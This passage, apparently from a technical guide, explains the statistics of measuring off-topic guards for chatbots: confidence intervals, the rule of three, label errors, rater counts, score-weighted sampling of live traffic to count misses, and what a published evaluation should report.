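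### The margin around a measured rate

If a guard has a measured rate r on n messages, the usual 95% confidence interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh messages, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate. Here n is the number of off-topic messages for recall and the number of on-topic messages for the false-positive rate. A guard that catches 180 of 200 off-topic messages has a recall of 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. If it also blocks 40 of 800 on-topic messages, its false-positive rate is 5%, give or take 1.5 points.

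The formula breaks down in small tests. After a perfect score, r(1 − r) is zero, so the interval has no width and the guard looks certain to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

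[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. This does roughly what adding two errors and two correct verdicts to the results would do. Another common method, the bootstrap, resamples the test results thousands of times. It did no better in these simulations, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also advises against it for tests of fewer than 100 items.

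When off-topic messages are rare, a small uncertainty in the false-positive rate can create a large uncertainty in precision. Suppose a guard blocks 5 of 500 on-topic test messages, a false-positive rate of 1%. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0.4% to 2.3%. If the guard catches 95% of off-topic messages and 2% of all messages are off-topic, its precision could be anywhere from 46% to 82%.

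### When a test finds no errors

If the true false-positive rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n on-topic messages is (1 − F)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when F is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a test with no false alarms in n on-topic messages gives an upper 95% limit on F of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had performed an operation on more than 30 patients without complications.

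Showing that a guard's false-positive rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 on-topic messages without one false alarm. If there are a few false alarms, the test has to be larger:

| False alarms in the test | Messages needed to show a rate below 1% | Messages needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

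A good guard will often fail the smallest of these tests. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without one. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs roughly 19,000 messages and can allow up to 12 false alarms.

### What published scores can support

Rzepka and colleagues report several perfect scores for their export-control guards on a set of 34 off-topic questions. By the exact calculation behind the rule of three, which gives a one-sided 95% limit, a perfect score on 34 questions is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 8%. A two-sided 95% interval would reach about 10%. Their best guard also had a perfect score on the larger set of 336 questions when they added three or more export-control terms, which lowers the one-sided limit to 0.9%.

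The guard blocked all 34 questions at each of five levels of added terms, for 170 correct verdicts. These are weaker evidence of its error rate than correct verdicts on 170 different questions would be, because a question that is easy to block with one added term is probably easy to block with two.

The human-written distractors in *CantTalkAboutThis* have a similar problem. The chatbot trained on GPT-4's data declined 74.7% of them, which fits 74 out of 99. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 9 points. But the experts wrote five distractors for each of 20 conversations, and those within a conversation may be similarly difficult. If the correlation between verdicts within a conversation is 0.2, the 99 distractors are only as informative as 55 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 11 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped questions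 is also unreliable in small tests, and they suggest a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

Comparing two guards on the same messages can take fewer labels, because only the messages on which they disagree matter. A smaller chatbot in the NVIDIA study declined 81% of the same distractors, or about 80 of 99. If it caught six that the other missed and missed none that the other caught, chance would produce such a one-sided result only 3% of the time. If it caught 13 that the other missed and missed 7 that the other caught, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The published totals fit either case, so they don't establish which chatbot is better at catching these distractors.

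All of these margins hold only if future messages come from the same source as the test messages. Another thousand questions from the same author would narrow the interval, but it takes leave-one-dataset-out testing to measure how the guard handles messages from a different source.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels also contain mistakes, and a larger test doesn't remove their effect. If 5% of the test labels are randomly flipped, the earlier formula gives a score of 94.1% for a guard that is right 99% of the time, and 95% for a perfect guard. A developer who knows the rate of label errors can work backwards to the true accuracy, but the errors add randomness, so the test needs about seven times as many messages for the same margin of error.

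When off-topic messages are rare, a few wrong labels in the test data can make a guard's measured recall much too low. Suppose the developer labels 10,000 real messages, of which 200 are off-topic, and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. Then 680 messages are labeled off-topic, but 490 of them are actually on-topic. A guard with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 185 of the 680, so its measured recall is 27%. Its measured false-positive rate is 1.1%, close to the true rate.

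An expert can correct this with fairly little work by rechecking the roughly 600 messages on which the guard and the label disagree, which brings the measured recall back to about 95%. The recheck misses any message that the guard and the annotator both got wrong. There are only about five here, but there could be many if the guard was trained on the same annotator's labels.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to search ten datasets for wrong labels, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Reviewers confirmed only about half of the suspected errors. The rates for the three text datasets were 1.1% (newsgroup posts sorted by topic), 2.9% (film reviews) and 3.9% (Amazon reviews). These are lower limits, because nobody checked the labels that the method didn't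 flag.

The mistakes were mostly systematic, and larger models had learned to reproduce them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models. But if mislabelled photographs had been 6% more prevalent, a small network would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels. The image models are old now, but a developer choosing between two guards could be misled in the same way, because the one with the higher score may just be better at copying the annotators' mistakes.

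### How many people should label each message

Korn and Welty reported in March 2026 that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten responses per item aren't enough for many common measures. With more than ten raters per message, a developer would need more than 30,000 labels for 3,000 test messages.

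For an off-topic guard, that would probably be a waste. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) describe the research behind the advice in more detail in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated tests in which one model answers exactly as human raters do and another answers from a distorted version of the raters' opinions. With between 1 and 500 raters per item, they looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell reliably which model was better.

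The best number of raters per item depended mainly on the measure. On a dataset of toxic comments, accuracy against the majority label needed 2,500 ratings and did best with one rater per comment. A measure that compares the full spread of opinions needed only 1,000 ratings, but with 120 raters per comment. Accuracy also did best with one or two raters on datasets of chatbot conversations and offensive posts. The main exception was a set of job-related tweets with 12 categories. Accuracy is the closest match for a guard that gives a yes-or-no verdict, so adding messages should help more than adding raters.

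These simulations are about choosing the better of two models, and Pandita and colleagues haven't checked them against newly collected data. Measuring a guard's actual error rate is harder, because label errors that affect both models equally still distort each model's score. Suppose each rater is wrong 10% of the time and the guard's true error is 1%. With one label on each of 3,000 messages, the measured error is 10.8%. With three labels on each of 1,000 messages and a majority vote, it is 3.7%, which is still far too high. Labelling each of the 3,000 messages once and having the person who wrote the scope recheck the 324 or so where the label and the guard disagree would take about the same effort and come much closer to 1%.

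### Why misses in live traffic are hard to count

After launch, the developer can measure false alarms easily because they are all among the blocked messages. If a guard with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 100,000 messages, of which 0.2% are off-topic, it blocks 1,188, and one person could label all of those in a few days. It lets through the other 98,812, only 10 of which are off-topic.

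If the developer checks a random 1,000 of the messages the guard let through, there is about a 90% chance of finding none of the off-topic messages it missed. If the developer checks 3,000 and finds none, there could still be up to 99 misses by the rule of three. Since the guard caught 190 off-topic messages, the developer would know only that its recall is probably above 66%.

Companies that measure harmful content have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Meta gives the example of estimating that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views are of content that breaks its nudity rules. Purely random sampling would require about 730,000 labelled views to produce a range that narrow, so Meta samples more heavily from the parts of its service where violations are more common.

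### Sampling by score

A guard's scores can direct the search in a similar way, since a message that scored just under the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero. The developer gives each message i a chance qᵢ of being in the sample, with higher chances for higher scores. To correct for this, each miss in the sample counts as 1/qᵢ misses:

estimated misses = Σ 1/qᵢ, summed over the misses in the sample

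Under Horvitz–Thompson weighting, a miss that had a one-in-two chance of selection counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar miss that the sample probably left out. The estimate is right on average over many samples, as long as every message has some chance of selection.

Suppose the guard's threshold is 0.5 and the developer can afford 1,000 labels, split evenly between two ranges of scores:

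| Score | Messages let through | Misses among them | Messages labelled | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 8 | 500 | 2 |
| Below 0.2 | 97,812 | 2 | 500 | 196 |

The developer will typically find four misses in the upper range and none in the lower one. The estimate is 4 × 2, or 8 misses, which gives a recall of 190 / 198, or 96%, compared with a true recall of 95%. If the developer had labeled a thousand randomly chosen messages instead, they would have found 0.1 misses on average.

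*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) proposes a smoother rule, in which the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the score. A message that scores 0.25 is then five times as likely to be in the sample as one that scores 0.01, rather than 25 times. This gives the most precise estimate if the scores are accurate probabilities. In case they aren't, the method draws part of the sample at random from all messages. With m messages and n labels, the chance of selection is approximately

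qᵢ = n × [g√pᵢ / Σ√pⱼ + (1 − g)/m]

where pᵢ is the score and g is the share of the sample chosen by score. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture, because sampling by score alone can miss a whole group of positives that the classifier consistently scores low.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) goes further and updates each item's chance of selection as labels come in, which helps when the original scores are poor. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, apply score-based sampling to Pinterest's live traffic every day. The risk scores only influence which content a language model labels.

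### Misses with confidently low scores

Sampling by score fails when most misses have very low scores. If eight of the ten misses in the example scored below 0.2 and two above it, the developer would typically find one miss, count it twice and conclude that recall was 99%. Off-topic requests in on-topic wording could easily cause this error, as could messages from unfamiliar sources. In the jailbreak tests by Majhi and colleagues, up to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks were confident misses.

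The weighting formula is still right on average, but only because of rare, large corrections. In the original example, about one sample in 100 includes a low-scoring miss. That miss counts as 196, so the estimated recall drops to 48%. In the other 99 samples, the low range seems to contain no misses. The developer should therefore apply the rule of three to that range separately. If a sample of 500 of the range's 97,812 messages contains no misses, the range could still contain as many as 587, so recall could be as low as 24%.

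Part of the solution is to keep sampling for longer. If the traffic stays much the same, 500 low-scoring messages a month come to 6,000 in a year. If the developer finds no misses among them, the estimate would be at most 49 misses per 100,000 messages and a recall of at least 77%. The developer can also use a different kind of classifier to pick out suspicious messages from the low range, since it may not miss the same ones as the guard.

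Using a language model to label far more messages than people could is tempting, but its mistakes bias the result. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which corrects the model's labels with a smaller set of human ones:

corrected rate = model's rate on all messages + (human rate − model's rate) on the messages people labelled

Suppose a model judges that 60% of 5,000 blocked messages are off-topic. People also label 400 of these messages and judge 52% of them off-topic, while the model judges 61% of the same 400 off-topic. Subtracting the 9-point difference from 60% gives a corrected precision of 51%. If the model and the people disagree on 15% of the messages, the margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 5 for the human labels alone. This modest gain would be even smaller for rare misses, because 500 human labels are too few to show whether the model overlooks one off-topic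 message in 1,000.

### What a published evaluation should report

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Standards bodies have begun to ask for more. According to ExecutiveGov, a 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. An off-topic guard needs a few other details as well, shown here with invented figures for the healthcare assistant:

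| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Misses, out of all off-topic test messages | 30 of 400 (7.5%, interval 5.3–10.5%) |
| False alarms, out of all on-topic test messages | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%, interval 0.5–1.2%) |
| Threshold and how the developer chose it | 0.6, chosen on 500 separate messages |
| Source of the test messages | Real users, in the month after the last training data |
| Labelling | Two people per message, Cohen's kappa 0.81, disputes settled by the author of the scope |
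| Off-topic share of traffic | 2%, from 2,000 random messages (interval 1.5–2.7%) |
| Search for live misses | 500 labels for scores of 0.2–0.6 and 500 below 0.2, with the misses found in each |

The counts in the first two rows matter most, because readers can use them to calculate an interval and can't recover them from an F1 score alone. Other developers can also use them to estimate how the guard would perform on their own traffic. With these error rates, about 70% of blocked messages would be off-topic if 2% of all messages were off-topic, but only 19% would be if 0.2% were.
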